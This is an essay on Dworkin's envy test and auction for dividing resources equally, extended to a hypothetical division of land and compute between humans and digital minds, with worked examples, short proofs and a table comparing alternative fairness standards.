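# The envy test between humans and digital minds that cannot use or judge each other's resources

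## Dworkin's auction and what the envy test asks

The envy test is a standard for judging whether some parties have divided a stock of resources equally. A division meets it when no party, going by its own values, would rather have what another party got. Economists worked out the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin carried it into political philosophy in 1981, in the second part of his essay *What Is Equality?*

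All of these writers had human beings in mind, who need food and shelter and can mostly tell what they would do with a neighbour's goods. Digital minds would make both assumptions doubtful. A digital mind is a computer-based mind that has interests of its own, or is supposed to have them for the sake of argument. Nobody has established that one exists. Such a mind would need compute, meaning chips and the running time on them, and might have no use for a pasture. Most people would not know what to do with a rack of chips. How much it matters that such parties pass the test depends on why anyone took it as a measure of equality in the first place, which goes back to Dworkin's island.

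### The auction

Dworkin asked what it would take for a society to devote an equal share of its resources to the life of each member. He rejected making everybody equally satisfied, because people with expensive tastes would then get more resources than people with modest ones. Giving everybody the same amount of the same things ignores differences in what people want. According to *Dworkin's Auction* (2019), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, he required a share to reflect both the tastes and ambitions of the person who gets it and those of the people who go without it.

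Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and no rescue likely for years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything and that they will divide the island equally. Dworkin admitted that a division can pass the envy test and still be unfair, so he used an auction to divide the resources and the envy test to check the result.

Each survivor receives the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. The auctioneer lists everything on the island as lots, and anyone who wants only part of a lot can have it split. He then proposes a price for each lot. If several people want a lot at its price, or nobody does, he changes the price and tries again until the market clears, with exactly one buyer for every lot. Any survivor can then propose different lots, which restarts the process. The survivors hand over their clamshells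 only when the market clears "and nobody wishes to repeat the process", as Williams and Otsuka put it in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*.

The prices meet the second requirement. The price a survivor pays for a lot depends on how much the others wanted it, so it measures what they give up when she gets it. In the example from the lecture notes, a tiny apartment in Manhattan can equal a large ranch in Wyoming by this measure, because so many other people would like the apartment.

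### Bundles, envy and efficiency

A bundle is everything one party holds after a division. On the island, this includes land, animals and timber. Dworkin later extended the comparison over time to include work and luck. One party envies another, in the technical sense, if it ranks the other's bundle above its own by its own values. Emotion is irrelevant, so a survivor who resents her neighbour does not envy him if she would refuse to swap bundles.

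In symbols, write A_i for the bundle of party i, and u_i for a function that gives a higher number to a bundle the better party i likes it. A division is envy-free when, for every pair of parties i and j,

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j).

The test uses party i's own values, u_i, to judge both i's bundle and j's. Party j's values judge both bundles in j's comparison, so nobody has to work out whether i is happier than j. Ten parties make ninety such comparisons, and the division fails if any one of them fails. A tie passes the test. Feldman and Weiman, in *Envy, Wealth, and Class Hierarchies*, define a person as not envying another if he likes his own bundle as well as he would like the other's.

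The economist Duncan Foley set out this condition in *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967). Hal Varian developed it in *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974), where he called a division "fair" only if it was both efficient and envy-free. The *Editors' Note* to Varian's later essay on Dworkin describes Dworkin's ideal as one that "relies heavily" on Foley and Varian's conception. In *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* (1985), Varian remarked that economists had already examined many of the same ideas but had seldom managed to explain them to non-economists.

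A division is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Efficiency and freedom from envy are separate properties. If one survivor takes the entire island, the division may well be efficient, since helping the others means taking something from him, but it is plainly not envy-free. If every survivor gets an identical pile, nobody can envy anybody, but people with different tastes could probably all become better off by swapping a few things.

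### Why equal budgets rule out envy

The link between the auction and the envy test has a short proof. Suppose all parties start with the same budget B and face the same prices.

1. Party j bought A_j, so A_j cost no more than B.
2. Party i also had B to spend, so party i could have afforded A_j.
3. Party i bought the bundle it liked best among those it could afford, and that was A_i.
4. So u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j), and since i and j were any two parties, nobody envies anybody.

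Such a market produces an equal-budget division. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* (2019), citing Varian, notes that under standard assumptions this division is both efficient and envy-free. That holds when the goods already exist. If people also have to work to produce them, there may be no division with both properties, as Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler pointed out in 1974.

In an example from Pomona College that illustrates the proof, Bob and John divide six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. In one outcome Bob has four baskets and one bottle, and John has two baskets and five bottles. In another Bob has four baskets and two bottles, and John has two baskets and four bottles. Neither man would trade bundles in either case, so both outcomes are envy-free, and the proof leaves open which one results. Since the two men have equal budgets, their bundles must cost the same, so a basket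 costs as much as two bottles in the first outcome and as much as one in the second. At either set of prices, three baskets and three bottles would have cost each man exactly his budget, so each could have bought an even split but chose something else.

But Bob does better in the second outcome, where he has an extra bottle, and John does better in the first. The test gives no reason to choose one outcome over the other. Dworkin can consistently reply that these are two ways of being equal. The lecturer allows that one could still count this against his theory, since the choice matters to Bob and John.

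Equal budgets are enough to make the outcome of Dworkin's auction envy-free, but they are not necessary. In a passage that Williams and Otsuka quote, Dworkin wrote that the auction would not have avoided envy, and "would have no appeal", if the survivors had come ashore with different amounts of money in their pockets. This is surely right about people who want roughly the same things, but it is not true in general. Suppose one survivor cares only for fishing grounds and has a hundred clamshells, while another cares only for timber and has ten. Each buys what he wants with no competition from the other, and neither would swap, so the division is envy-free although the first had ten times the purchasing power.

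That gap is one reason to take seriously Heath's (2004) complaint in *Dworkin's auction* that Dworkin makes the test and the auction look conceptually connected when they are not. Identical piles meet the test without any auction, and an auction may not produce a division that meets it, because the result depends on conditions that, Heath argues, Dworkin did not see were so idealised. Indivisible goods can easily violate these conditions. Suppose the island has one cow, and two survivors would each rather have it than everything else their clamshells could buy. Both want the cow at any price within their equal budgets, and neither can pay more, so no price leaves exactly one buyer and the auction never ends.

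Heath argues against Dworkin's conclusion that equality creates a presumption in favour of markets, and he thinks that someone who cares about equal resources can drop it. If the auction and the envy test are separate, we also cannot infer that the parties had equal means when they made a division just because that division is envy-free.

In Dworkin's wording, a division is not equal if, once it is complete, anyone would prefer someone else's bundle. Envy therefore proves inequality, but this wording leaves open whether the absence of envy proves equality. Class notes from Pomona College give a stronger version, in which a distribution is equal "if and only if" it passes the test. The two versions rarely give different results for people with broadly similar needs, which may be why readers so easily treat them as the same.

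### Whose values count

One could instead measure bundles by an outside standard, such as income or an official index of what makes a life go well, and so compare any two bundles whatever their owners thought of them. Parr (2018), in *How to Identify Disadvantage*, calls this the Metric Test and rejects it. On his own version of the envy test, which compares opportunities instead of holdings, a person is disadvantaged relative to others if and only if they envy another's opportunities. This is again the strong, two-way reading, which Parr adopts deliberately.

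The envy test leaves it to each person to determine whether she is disadvantaged, and a comparison with an income test shows why one might want that. A monk who owns next to nothing may not want to change places with a banker. If officials go by income, they decide how good the monk's options are, which seems to be for him to decide. They also have to tell him, against his own considered view, that his life offers him less than the banker's does, and it is hard to do that respectfully. The banker then has to fund a transfer that the monk never thought he was owed. Going by income can also deny help to a woman who would gladly swap with her neighbour, because their incomes happen to match.

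These are good reasons for letting people judge their own bundles, but doing so makes the test depend on whatever shaped their judgement. A daughter whose parents raised her to believe that farms go to sons may not envy her brother his farm, and the division then passes. Whether it should pass depends on which preferences count, the ones she has or the ones she would have had with a different upbringing. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* (1997) attributes much of the confusion about Dworkin's theory to his lack of precision on this sort of point, and argues that both the preferences in the test and the test itself need restating. The worry is greater with a digital mind, since its makers may have directly shaped what it wants.

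Replacing the digital mind's own values with a human standard would hardly be an improvement, though. If it is doubtful that an official can say what a monk's life is worth to him, it is far more doubtful that an outsider can say what an hour of running time is worth to a digital mind. As the parties grow less alike, the case for consulting each party's own values gets stronger, but it also becomes more likely that those values will give a party little basis for judging the other's bundle.

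### Bundles one cannot use and bundles one cannot rank

Two things can go wrong with the right-hand side of the inequality, u_i(A_j), which is how much party i would like party j's bundle.

In the first case, party i cannot use the bundle. Suppose a woman could have a digital mind's running time but could neither sell it nor use it for any purpose of her own. She knows it would do nothing for her, so u_i(A_j) is defined but low. The comparison can be made, and she ranks her own bundle higher. The problem is that she would still do so if the digital mind held a thousand times as much, since she would have no use for that either.

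The second is that party i cannot rank the bundle. Suppose that the digital mind's holdings include the right to run a second copy of itself, or to think at ten times its present speed. A person who asks herself whether she would rather have that than her house may find that she has no answer. This is different from indifference, which would mean judging the two equally good. u_i(A_j) is then undefined, and the wording of the test matters. "Nobody prefers another's bundle" is true in her case because she has no preference, but "Everybody likes their own bundle at least as well" is not, because she has no ranking. Feldman and Weiman use both wordings within a page, which is harmless for their purposes because the two are equivalent when everyone can rank every bundle.

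Two parties pass the envy test trivially if they pass only because they cannot use, or cannot rank, each other's bundles. The two cases call for different remedies. A woman who cannot use the running time might envy its owner once there is a buyer for it, since she could then exchange it for something she wants. If she cannot rank the right to a second copy, she needs information first, and there may be none that would help her.

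On the island, people passed the envy test because everyone had the same means, could have bought anyone else's bundle, and chose not to. If humans and digital minds pass only because they cannot use or judge each other's resources, they would still pass if one side had started with a hundred times the purchasing power of the other. Does passing in this way still show that the two have equal shares?

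## A division of eggs and claret that passes the test and is still unfair

Dworkin asked a version of this question about human beings and answered no. In the 1981 essay, before any auction, the survivors choose one of themselves to divide up the island. The divider cannot make identical piles, because there may be five milking cows for eight people, and the land varies in quality and in the uses it suits. Dworkin supposes that after much trial and error the divider still finds a set of bundles, one for each survivor, that nobody would want to swap.

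Dworkin then imagines him doing it by turning everything on the island, through magic or trade with a neighbouring island, into plovers' eggs and claret from before phylloxera, the insect that ruined the French vineyards in the nineteenth century. He hands out identical bundles of baskets and bottles. All the survivors are delighted except one, who hates both eggs and claret.

This man does not prefer anyone's bundle to his own, so the division meets the envy test. Dworkin concludes that he will still feel that the divider has not treated him as an equal, because he prefers what he would have had if the divider had dealt more fairly with the initial resources. The eggs and claret allude to Dworkin's companion essay. *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* (May 1995) recounts how a man called Louis deliberately acquires a taste for them in that essay, where the puzzle is whether other people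 must pay for it. In the division here, everyone gets these luxuries, which leaves the man with plainer tastes worse off than a fairer division would.

Dworkin thought a less dramatic version of the problem would arise without any magic. Any set of bundles suits some tastes better than another set would. If several sets pass the test, whichever one the divider picks, somebody will wish he had picked another, even though that person would not swap bundles with anyone. The divider's choice is arbitrary, and the person who loses by it has a complaint that is not about envy.

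### What the man who hates eggs is comparing

For the division A that the divider made, the envy test compares u_i(A_i), survivor i's utility from his own bundle, with u_i(A_j), his utility from a neighbour's. The man who hates eggs is instead comparing u_i(A_i) with u_i(B_i), his utility from the bundle he would have had under some other division B. Nobody on the island holds B_i, so comparing his bundle with his neighbours' will not reveal his loss.

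*The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton 2000) gives a case where such a comparison does work. Ann and Beth have the same goals, but Ann lives in better material surroundings for pursuing them. Both women would rather be in Ann's position, so the division fails the test. The man who hates eggs, by contrast, lives among people who have nothing he wants.

His complaint must be that B is fairer than A, not just that he would do better under it, since nearly everyone would do better under some other division. A survivor who would like to own the whole island, for example, would do better under a division that gave it to him. So Dworkin has to explain what makes B fairer.

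Also requiring efficiency does not solve the problem, and in this case makes it worse. Suppose there are ten survivors, each with a hundred eggs and ten bottles of claret. Nine of them like eggs and claret and have the same tastes, while the tenth has no use for either. Dividing his share equally among the others makes nine people better off and nobody worse off, so the equal division was inefficient, and the efficient one leaves him with nothing. He still envies nobody, so this division passes the test trivially and would be fair by Varian's definition.

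### Apples, oranges and later trades

*The Market, Preferences, and Equality* (1994) has a simpler example of the arbitrariness. A divider gives three people 33 oranges and 33 apples each. A likes the two fruits equally well, B likes only apples, and C likes only oranges. The bundles are identical, so nobody envies anybody. But A has 66 pieces of fruit that he likes, and B and C have 33 each.

An auction with equal budgets would do better. Only equal prices for the two fruits clear the market, since at any other prices A would want only the cheaper fruit and there would not be enough of it. At equal prices everyone can afford 66 pieces. B buys 66 apples, C buys 66 oranges, and A gets the remaining 33 of each. A is as well off as before, and the other two have twice as much of what they like.

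However, B and C can reach the same result without an auction if B trades his 33 oranges for C's 33 apples. The example shows that a division can pass the envy test while favouring one taste, but trading would soon remove this particular unfairness.

Dworkin replied to the suggestion that trade will fix an unfair division by saying that some people will start with bundles they like better than the ones they would have had under the other set of bundles, so they will have no reason to trade their way back to it. That seems right in general, though it does not apply to the fruit. It applies fully to the eggs, because the man who hates them has no one to trade with. If the fruit divider had first pressed all the apples into cider, and B did not drink cider, B would be in the same position. Most of the harm comes from the conversion, which destroyed what the man wanted before anybody made up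 a bundle.

### How the bidders can change the lots

Dworkin's remedy is to have the divider hold an auction, because its rules let any survivor have a lot split or propose different lots.

The auctioneer lists fields, cows and timber. The man who hates eggs wants a garden in the corner of a large field, so he has that corner listed as a separate lot and bids for it. The others are free to buy the rest and trade it to the neighbouring island for eggs and claret. They can trade only what they have bought, so the man gets his garden unless someone outbids him.

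People can still imagine other envy-free divisions that they would have preferred. Dworkin answers that everyone had an equal part in bringing about the actual one, since everyone spent an equal stock of clamshells. This is meant to distinguish the auction from a clever divider. *The Market, Preferences, and Equality* points out in a footnote that Dworkin cannot rule out a divider who arrives at the same division the auction would have produced. He has to hold that a divider may make a mistake and that the auction cannot.

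But letting bidders redraw the lots can leave the auction with no price that clears the market. Suppose a small wood has two trees. Ann would give up to ten clamshells for the pair and nothing for a single tree. Beth would give up to six for one tree and nothing for a second. Both have other things to spend their clamshells on. If the auctioneer sells the wood whole, any price between six and ten gives it to Ann. Beth then asks him to split it, as she is entitled to do. At any price below five clamshells a tree, the two women want three trees between them. Between five and six, only Beth buys, and one tree is left over. Above six, neither buys. At exactly five, Ann doesn't care whether she takes both trees or none, so total demand is either one or three. No price clears the market, so the auction cannot end. Dworkin needs bidders to be able to challenge the lots, but he cannot also assume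 that every list of lots they settle on will have a price that clears the market.

### Selling things in their least processed form

The rules about lots help only with the goods that remain when the bidding opens. If the auctioneer brings only eggs and claret, he can grant every request to split a basket and the man who hates eggs will still gain nothing.

Dworkin later addressed this in *The Place of Liberty* (1987), the third part of *What Is Equality?*, which became the chapter on liberty in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). There he adds a principle of abstraction, under which the auctioneer must offer resources in the most abstract form possible, the one that gives bidders the most room to fit their bids to their own plans. Iron ore is more abstract than steel, and open land more abstract than a football pitch.

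A price is supposed to measure what other people give up. If the auctioneer has only eggs to sell, the price of an egg depends on how much people want eggs. Nobody can bid for the garden that the eggs replaced, so its value to the man who wanted it doesn't affect any price. If the garden itself were for sale, anyone who wanted to turn it into eggs would have to outbid him.

Dworkin applies the principle to legal rules as well as to materials, which is why it belongs in a chapter on liberty. A plot on which the owner may build, farm or hold prayer meetings is more abstract than the same plot with a ban on prayer meetings. Someone who wanted it for prayer would bid less under the ban, so the price would be lower than the value of what she was giving up. Dworkin therefore presumes that people should be free to do as they like with what they buy, and allows restrictions mainly to protect people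 and property or to correct market failures. Clayton places this within Dworkin's larger project of showing that liberty and equality, correctly understood, belong to a single ideal. Isaiah Berlin had insisted that protecting liberty conflicts with pursuing social justice.

Critics have asked whether these parts fit together. Otsuka (2004) took up the subject in *Liberty, equality, envy, and abstraction*, a chapter in *Dworkin and his critics*, which includes Dworkin's replies to the contributors.

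The least processed form of a resource is usually the most flexible, but not always. Grapes can become wine or raisins, and wine cannot become grapes, so the auctioneer should sell the grapes. But suppose the survivors on the island salvage a finished plough from the wreck. Melting it down would give them less processed iron, but they could not plough with it this spring. Dworkin's reasoning supports flexibility, so the plough should stay a plough. Flexibility also depends on the bidder. If only one survivor can smelt, selling ore leaves every use of the iron open to him, while the others must hire him or go without. Dworkin can reply that the smelter's labour is a real cost and that the price of steel ought to include it. That is fair where someone is willing to be hired. It is less convincing where nobody can do the conversion that a particular bidder needs, because she then cannot use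 the options that the abstract form is supposed to keep open.

### When several price lists clear the market

Suppose the auctioneer sells the right things in the right form, and everyone has the same number of clamshells. Bob and John, the two men dividing six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine, can still end up with either of their two outcomes.

Fairly ordinary tastes would produce both. Suppose Bob has a use for only four baskets and John for only two, and each would give up more than three bottles for a basket he can use. Let a basket cost p bottles. All the goods are worth 6p + 6 bottles, so each man's budget is 3p + 3.

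1. Bob spends 4p on eggs and has 3 − p left for wine.
2. John spends 2p on eggs and has 3 + p left for wine.
3. Together they buy six baskets and six bottles, whatever p is.

So every price from zero up to three bottles a basket clears the market. Since the budgets are equal, nobody envies anybody at any of these prices. But the price changes how the wine is divided. If it is close to zero, Bob and John get about three bottles each. If it is one bottle, Bob gets two and John gets four, and if it is three, Bob gets none and John gets all six.

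This is a problem for Dworkin's rule that the auction ends only when nobody wants to run it again. Whatever the price, Bob would like a lower one and John a higher one. If disliking the price is enough to demand another round, the auction never ends. Otherwise, the auctioneer stops at the first price that clears the market, and his opening proposal may have decided who gets the wine. Although the two men had equal clamshells, it is hard to argue that their purchases settled the outcome.

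In a footnote to the 1981 essay, Dworkin conceded that the auction might have several equilibria. He supposed that people would realize they could not do better by running it again and would settle on one equilibrium for practical reasons. If he was wrong about that, he was willing to count it as one of the ways his theory was incomplete.

The lecturer at Pomona College seems to have wavered on how serious this is. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) suggests that it might make things easier, since an equal division is easier to reach if there are many of them. In the 2018 version of the course notes, the lecturer observes that nobody applies the envy test to the price lists themselves and calls this "a significant gap in the theory". Both remarks are true. Having many equal divisions helps someone who only needs to reach one, but it doesn't help Bob. One could add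 a rule, such as taking the middle price or tossing a coin between the two men's favourites, but the reason for choosing that rule would have to come from outside the envy test. The auction can hardly be infallible if it has many possible answers and no way of choosing among them.

Still, Bob's complaint is weaker than that of the man who hates eggs. Both men can always afford an even split, so at every one of these prices each does at least as well, in his own judgment, as he would with an even share of everything for sale. The man who hates eggs did worse than he would have with an even share of the island's original land and animals. That share would have included some garden, which he would have preferred to any quantity of claret. This comparison gives Dworkin at least part of the explanation he owes of what fairer treatment would be, though it works only once somebody has settled what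 there was to share.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Dworkin also considered an island where the only resources are plovers' eggs and old claret. The survivors auction them, and the man who hates both ends up as badly off as he was under the divider. Dworkin thought this man was unlucky in where he washed ashore but could not complain that the division was unequal.

Everyone could hold the same bundles and have the same preferences on both islands, so both divisions pass the envy test. Yet the man has a complaint about how the divider treated him on only one of the islands. The envy test depends only on final bundles and preferences, so its result must be the same for both. If Dworkin is right about both islands, passing the test cannot be enough for equality. Clayton accordingly reads the test as a necessary condition, and notes that Dworkin thought justice forbids certain kinds of arbitrariness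 that are compatible with passing it.

A defender of the stronger reading, on which a division is equal if and only if it passes, has one good reply left, which is to count the divider's power to decide what the island would become as part of his bundle. The man who hates eggs would gladly have had that power, so he envied the divider after all. I think this is the right place to look for the unfairness, but it does not save the test as Dworkin states it. He applies it once the division is complete, when the island is gone and nobody holds the power any more. To find the envy, one has to ask who controlled the original resources before the bundles existed.

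Someone therefore has to decide what the parties are dividing before the envy test can be useful, and that decision can matter more than everything after it. Selling electricity, for example, differs from selling the food or running time already made with it.

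## Land for humans and compute for digital minds

Suppose there is a fixed total of 100 hectares of land and 100 units of compute to divide between humans and digital minds. Humans value only land, digital minds value only compute, and each party prefers more of its own good to less. Nobody can turn one good into the other or sell either to an outsider. In reality their needs would overlap, because a digital mind's chips take up land and many people pay for computing. Assuming no overlap makes it easy to work out exactly which divisions the envy test rules out.

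### One human and one digital mind

With one of each, a division passes if the human has at least as much land as the digital mind and the digital mind has at least as much compute as the human. All of these pass:

- The human takes all the land and the digital mind takes all the compute.
- Each takes 50 hectares and 50 units.
- The human takes 60 hectares and 50 units, and the digital mind takes 40 hectares and 50 units.
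- The human takes all the land, the digital mind takes one unit, and 99 units lie idle.
- The human takes one hectare, the digital mind takes one unit, and 99 per cent of both goods lies idle.

Leaving both humans and digital minds with nothing would also pass the envy test. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives the example of a single item that two parties both want. If one gets it, the other is envious, but if neither does, the division is envy-free because there is nothing to envy.

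The last division on the list passes the envy test only while the spare goods are left unused. If the divider gives the 99 spare hectares to the digital mind and the 99 spare units of compute to the human, each is exactly as well off as before by its own judgment, but each would now gladly swap, so the division fails. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fair division, requires every division to hand out the whole stock. Under that rule, a division passes the envy test only if each party gets at least half of the good it wants. The human, for example, must have at least as much land as the digital mind, and the two amounts add up to 100 hectares.

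Only one of the divisions that pass the envy test is also efficient, and it gives the human all the land and the digital mind all the compute. If any land lies idle or belongs to the digital mind, giving it to the human makes her better off and nobody worse off, and the same holds for giving compute to the digital mind. This result needs the strict form of efficiency. Thomson also defines a weaker form, which a division meets unless another division would make every party better off. The weaker form allows the human to have all 100 hectares while the digital mind has one unit of compute and the other 99 lie idle, because no other division would make the human better off.

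In the efficient division, the human owns only land, which is useless to the digital mind, and the digital mind owns only compute, which is useless to the human. No transfer could help either of them, so anyone who calls the division unfair cannot complain that one party is keeping something the other ought to have. This would be just as true with 100 hectares of land and one unit of compute. The digital mind might then have a poor existence, but it would be like Dworkin's man on the island that held only eggs and claret, who was unlucky but had no claim against his neighbours.

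### Ten humans and a thousand digital minds

If 10 humans and 1,000 digital minds divide the same stock, with each human getting 10 hectares and each digital mind 0.1 units of compute, the 1,010 parties make 1,019,090 comparisons. Of these, 20,000 are between a human and a digital mind, and they all pass automatically because neither party's bundle contains any of the good that the other wants.

That leaves 90 comparisons among humans and 999,000 among digital minds. Two humans don't envy each other only if they have the same amount of land, so all ten must have equal amounts. Likewise, all the digital minds must have equal amounts of compute. So as long as neither group holds the other's good, the envy test splits into two tests, one for land among the humans and one for compute among the digital minds.

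If each human gets a hectares of land and each digital mind gets b units of compute, every combination with a up to 10 and b up to 0.1 passes the envy test, because no condition links a and b. For example, giving each human 10 hectares and each digital mind 0.0001 units would pass, even though almost all the compute would sit idle. Efficiency requires using up both stocks, which gives a = 10 and b = 0.1, but it doesn't compare a human's share with a digital mind's. If another 1,000 digital minds appear, b falls to 0.05 and a stays at 10.

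Suppose a digital mind needs 0.2 units of compute to keep running. If all 1,000 get 0.1 units each, they are all destitute, but the division still passes the envy test because none of them would want to swap with another. Giving 0.2 units to 500 of them and nothing to the rest would keep half of them running, but this division fails the test because the 500 without compute envy the others.

The equal division is efficient if 0.1 units are still worth something to a digital mind, perhaps because it can run for a while before it stops. If anything below 0.2 units is worthless to it, the equal division is inefficient, because concentrating the compute would help some digital minds and harm none. Then no division is both efficient and envy-free, since any efficient one leaves at least 500 digital minds with too little compute and envious of those with enough. The theorem that efficient, envy-free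 divisions exist, as Thomson states it, assumes that having more of every good is always better, which is not true of a digital mind that gains nothing from 0.1 units. A lottery for 500 shares of 0.2 units would treat all the digital minds alike before the draw, and taking turns might be better still if pausing does not harm a digital mind.

The test can also pass a division in which a transfer would plainly help somebody. If each human gets one hectare and each digital mind gets 0.09 hectares along with its 0.1 units of compute, the digital minds hold 90 of the 100 hectares and can't use any of them. No human envies any digital mind, because each human compares her one hectare with a single digital mind's 0.09. If one digital mind held all 90 hectares, all ten humans would envy it. Moving the land to the humans would give each of them nine more hectares without making any digital mind worse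 off. Here the pass does hide an unfair division, and only the efficiency requirement rules it out.

The envy test limits this, because no digital mind can hold more land than any human does. If the divider hands out all the land, each human must get at least 100/1,010 hectares, about 0.099. With a million digital minds, that minimum would be about one square metre. The ten humans could hold at most 0.099 units of useless compute each, just under one unit in total, so the digital minds would lose only about 1 per cent of their compute. Because the test compares individual bundles, a large group can take most of what a small group needs, as long as no member of the large group holds more of it than any member of the small group.

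Thomson describes several tests that compare groups instead of individuals. In one of them, a division fails if any group could do better by sharing out what another group holds, after adjusting for the groups' sizes. Comparing all the humans with all the digital minds doesn't reveal the problem, because the adjustment turns the 90 hectares back into 0.09 per head. Comparing mixed groups does. If one human and one digital mind share out what another such pair holds, which is 1.09 hectares and 0.1 units of compute, the human can do better and the digital mind no worse, so the division fails. The test works here because a mixed group can move land from a member that has no use for it to one that does, but an efficiency requirement would detect the same problem more directly.

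### What equal market value means

The division with 10 hectares per human and 0.1 units of compute per digital mind is also the equal-budget division. If each of the 1,010 parties has a budget of 1, the ten humans spend it all on land, so 100 hectares sell for 10 in total, or 0.1 a hectare. The thousand digital minds spend theirs on compute, so 100 units sell for 1,000, or 10 a unit. Ten hectares and 0.1 units therefore both cost 1, and everyone's bundle has the same market value.

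Trade leads to the same result. Suppose every party starts with an even share of everything, 0.099 hectares of land and 0.099 units of compute. At these prices, about 99 per cent of each human's purchasing power comes from compute that she cannot use. The ten humans sell their compute, about one unit in all, and use the proceeds to buy the digital minds' 99 hectares. Each human ends up with 101 times the land she started with, and each digital mind gains 1 per cent more compute. Both sides are better off by their own standards, but the gap between those gains makes it hard to feel sure that this is equal treatment.

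A unit of compute costs a hundred times as much as a hectare of land here because a thousand digital minds bid for compute and only ten humans bid for land. Equal market value means that no party had more money than any other, not that 10 hectares do as much for a human as 0.1 units do for a digital mind, or that either party has enough. With 2,000 digital minds, the price of compute would double to 20 and each mind would get 0.05 units, but every bundle would still be worth 1.

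Like the survivors who wanted only fishing grounds or only timber, the humans and digital minds would pass the envy test even with unequal budgets. If each human had 100 to spend and each digital mind still had 1, land would cost 10 a hectare, and everyone would buy what they bought before.

This could not happen among people whose tastes vary continuously. Thomson reports a 1976 result of Varian's for a very large population of such people. If a division is efficient and envy-free, and bundles change smoothly from one person to the next, then it must be an equal-budget division. To see why, let t stand for a person's place in the range of tastes, z(t) for that person's bundle and p for the prices.

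1. Person t likes z(t) at least as well as the bundles of people with nearly the same tastes, so a small step along the range to a neighbour's bundle brings t no gain.
2. In an efficient division, people value small changes in goods in proportion to the prices.
3. So the neighbour's bundle must cost the same as t's, or in symbols p·z′(t) = 0.
4. Since this holds at every point in the range, every bundle costs the same.

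In the land and compute case, humans care only about land and digital minds care only about compute. No one has tastes in between, so the envy test does not require the two groups to have equal budgets. If many humans wanted some compute and many digital minds wanted some land, the test would tie the two groups' budgets much more closely together.

### Three other tests

Economists have proposed other standards for an equal division, and three of them are easy to apply to these cases.

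The simplest alternative to the envy test is no-domination, under which no party may have at least as much of every good as another party and more of at least one. A divider can check this without knowing what anyone wants.

The equal-division guarantee, which Thomson calls the equal-division lower bound, is met when each party likes its bundle at least as much as an even share of everything. This comparison explained the complaint of the man who hated eggs. With one human and one digital mind, an even share is 50 hectares of land and 50 units of compute. With 1,010 parties, it is about 0.099 hectares and 0.099 units.

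*Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (Pazner and Schmeidler, 1978) introduced egalitarian-equivalence. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single reference bundle that every party finds exactly as good as its own. Giving everyone the same bundle is clearly fair, and the division leaves each party as well off as if everyone had received the reference bundle. There need not be enough resources to do that. When each human has 10 hectares and each digital mind has 0.1 units of compute, the reference bundle is 10 hectares and 0.1 units, and giving it to all 1,010 parties would take 10,100 hectares and 101 units. Some economists object to judging a division by comparing it with one that could not be carried out. Thomson thinks such comparisons are reasonable, and points out that theories of bargaining and social choice use them too.

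| Division | Envy test | No-domination | Equal-division guarantee | Egalitarian-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each: all land to the human, all compute to the digital mind | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One of each: one hectare and one unit, the rest idle | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| One of each: human has 60 hectares and 50 units, digital mind has 40 hectares and 50 units | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
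| 10 humans with 10 hectares each, 1,000 digital minds with 0.1 units each | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10 humans with one hectare each, 1,000 digital minds with 0.09 hectares and 0.1 units each | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

No-domination is normally a weaker requirement than the envy test, because a party that always wants more of everything will envy anyone who has more of everything. Here the 60–40 division fails no-domination, but nobody minds it, because the digital mind does not care that the human has 20 more hectares. If nobody can sell land, this failure does not seem to be a real problem.

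The equal-division guarantee does better with one party on each side, where it rejects the division that leaves 99 per cent of everything idle. But the guarantee shrinks as the number of parties grows. With 1,010 parties, a human with one hectare has ten times her guarantee. The destitute digital minds also pass, because their 0.1 units each are slightly more than an equal share.

Egalitarian-equivalence does not help with comparisons between the groups. Whenever all humans have the same land and all digital minds have the same compute, one can combine a human's land and a digital mind's compute into a reference bundle. Each party ignores the part it cannot use, so the standard amounts to the same two within-group tests as before.

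A stricter version fixes the proportions of the reference bundle in advance. The stock contains as many hectares as units, so one might choose a bundle with equal numbers of each. Each human must then have as many hectares as each digital mind has units. The digital minds cannot have more than 0.1 units each, so the humans get 0.1 hectares each and 99 hectares lie idle. This limits one group by reference to the other, but only by taking land from humans without giving anything to anyone. The theorem that an efficient division of this kind always exists assumes that more of any good makes every party better off, which is true of neither group here. One could instead choose a reference bundle with 100 hectares per unit, and the efficient division would pass. But picking that ratio means deciding how much human land counts as equal to how much compute, which the envy test was meant to avoid.

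A divider can at least recognise a trivial pass without any such ratio. Thomson describes measuring how comfortably a party passes by multiplying the other party's bundle until the first party is indifferent between that bundle and its own. The factor is one for two humans with 10 hectares each, and about 11 for a human with one hectare facing a digital mind with 0.09. For a human facing a digital mind that has only compute, no factor is large enough, because any multiple of no land is still no land. If no factor works, the divider knows that the pass is no evidence of how much the two parties have, but she still does not know whether one of them is worse off.

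### Whether anyone has a claim to what they cannot use

One could accept all this and say that the test still gives the right answer. On this view nobody has a claim to something they cannot use, so the digital minds have no complaint about a human's 10 hectares. The view fits Dworkin's reasoning about prices well, since the digital minds lose nothing when humans have the land. It also explains why the stricter form of egalitarian-equivalence seems perverse, since leaving 99 hectares idle to match the poverty of the digital minds would not benefit them.

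However, the principle does not always support the envy test. If each digital mind holds 0.09 hectares, the division passes the test, even though the digital minds have no claim to that land under the principle. Anyone who relies on the principle needs to require efficiency as well. The principle also depends on the good having no use at all, even in trade, because a digital mind that could exchange land for compute would have reason to want some.

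The opposing view is that passing the envy test hides how unequal these lives are. Ten humans with 10 hectares each may live comfortably while a thousand digital minds stop running. On this view, a standard of equality that accepts such an outcome misses what matters most. Holcombe, in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, calls equating lack of envy with fairness "fundamentally flawed". But saying that the digital minds are worse off than the humans requires a scale for comparing both kinds of life, and the envy test is designed to avoid one.

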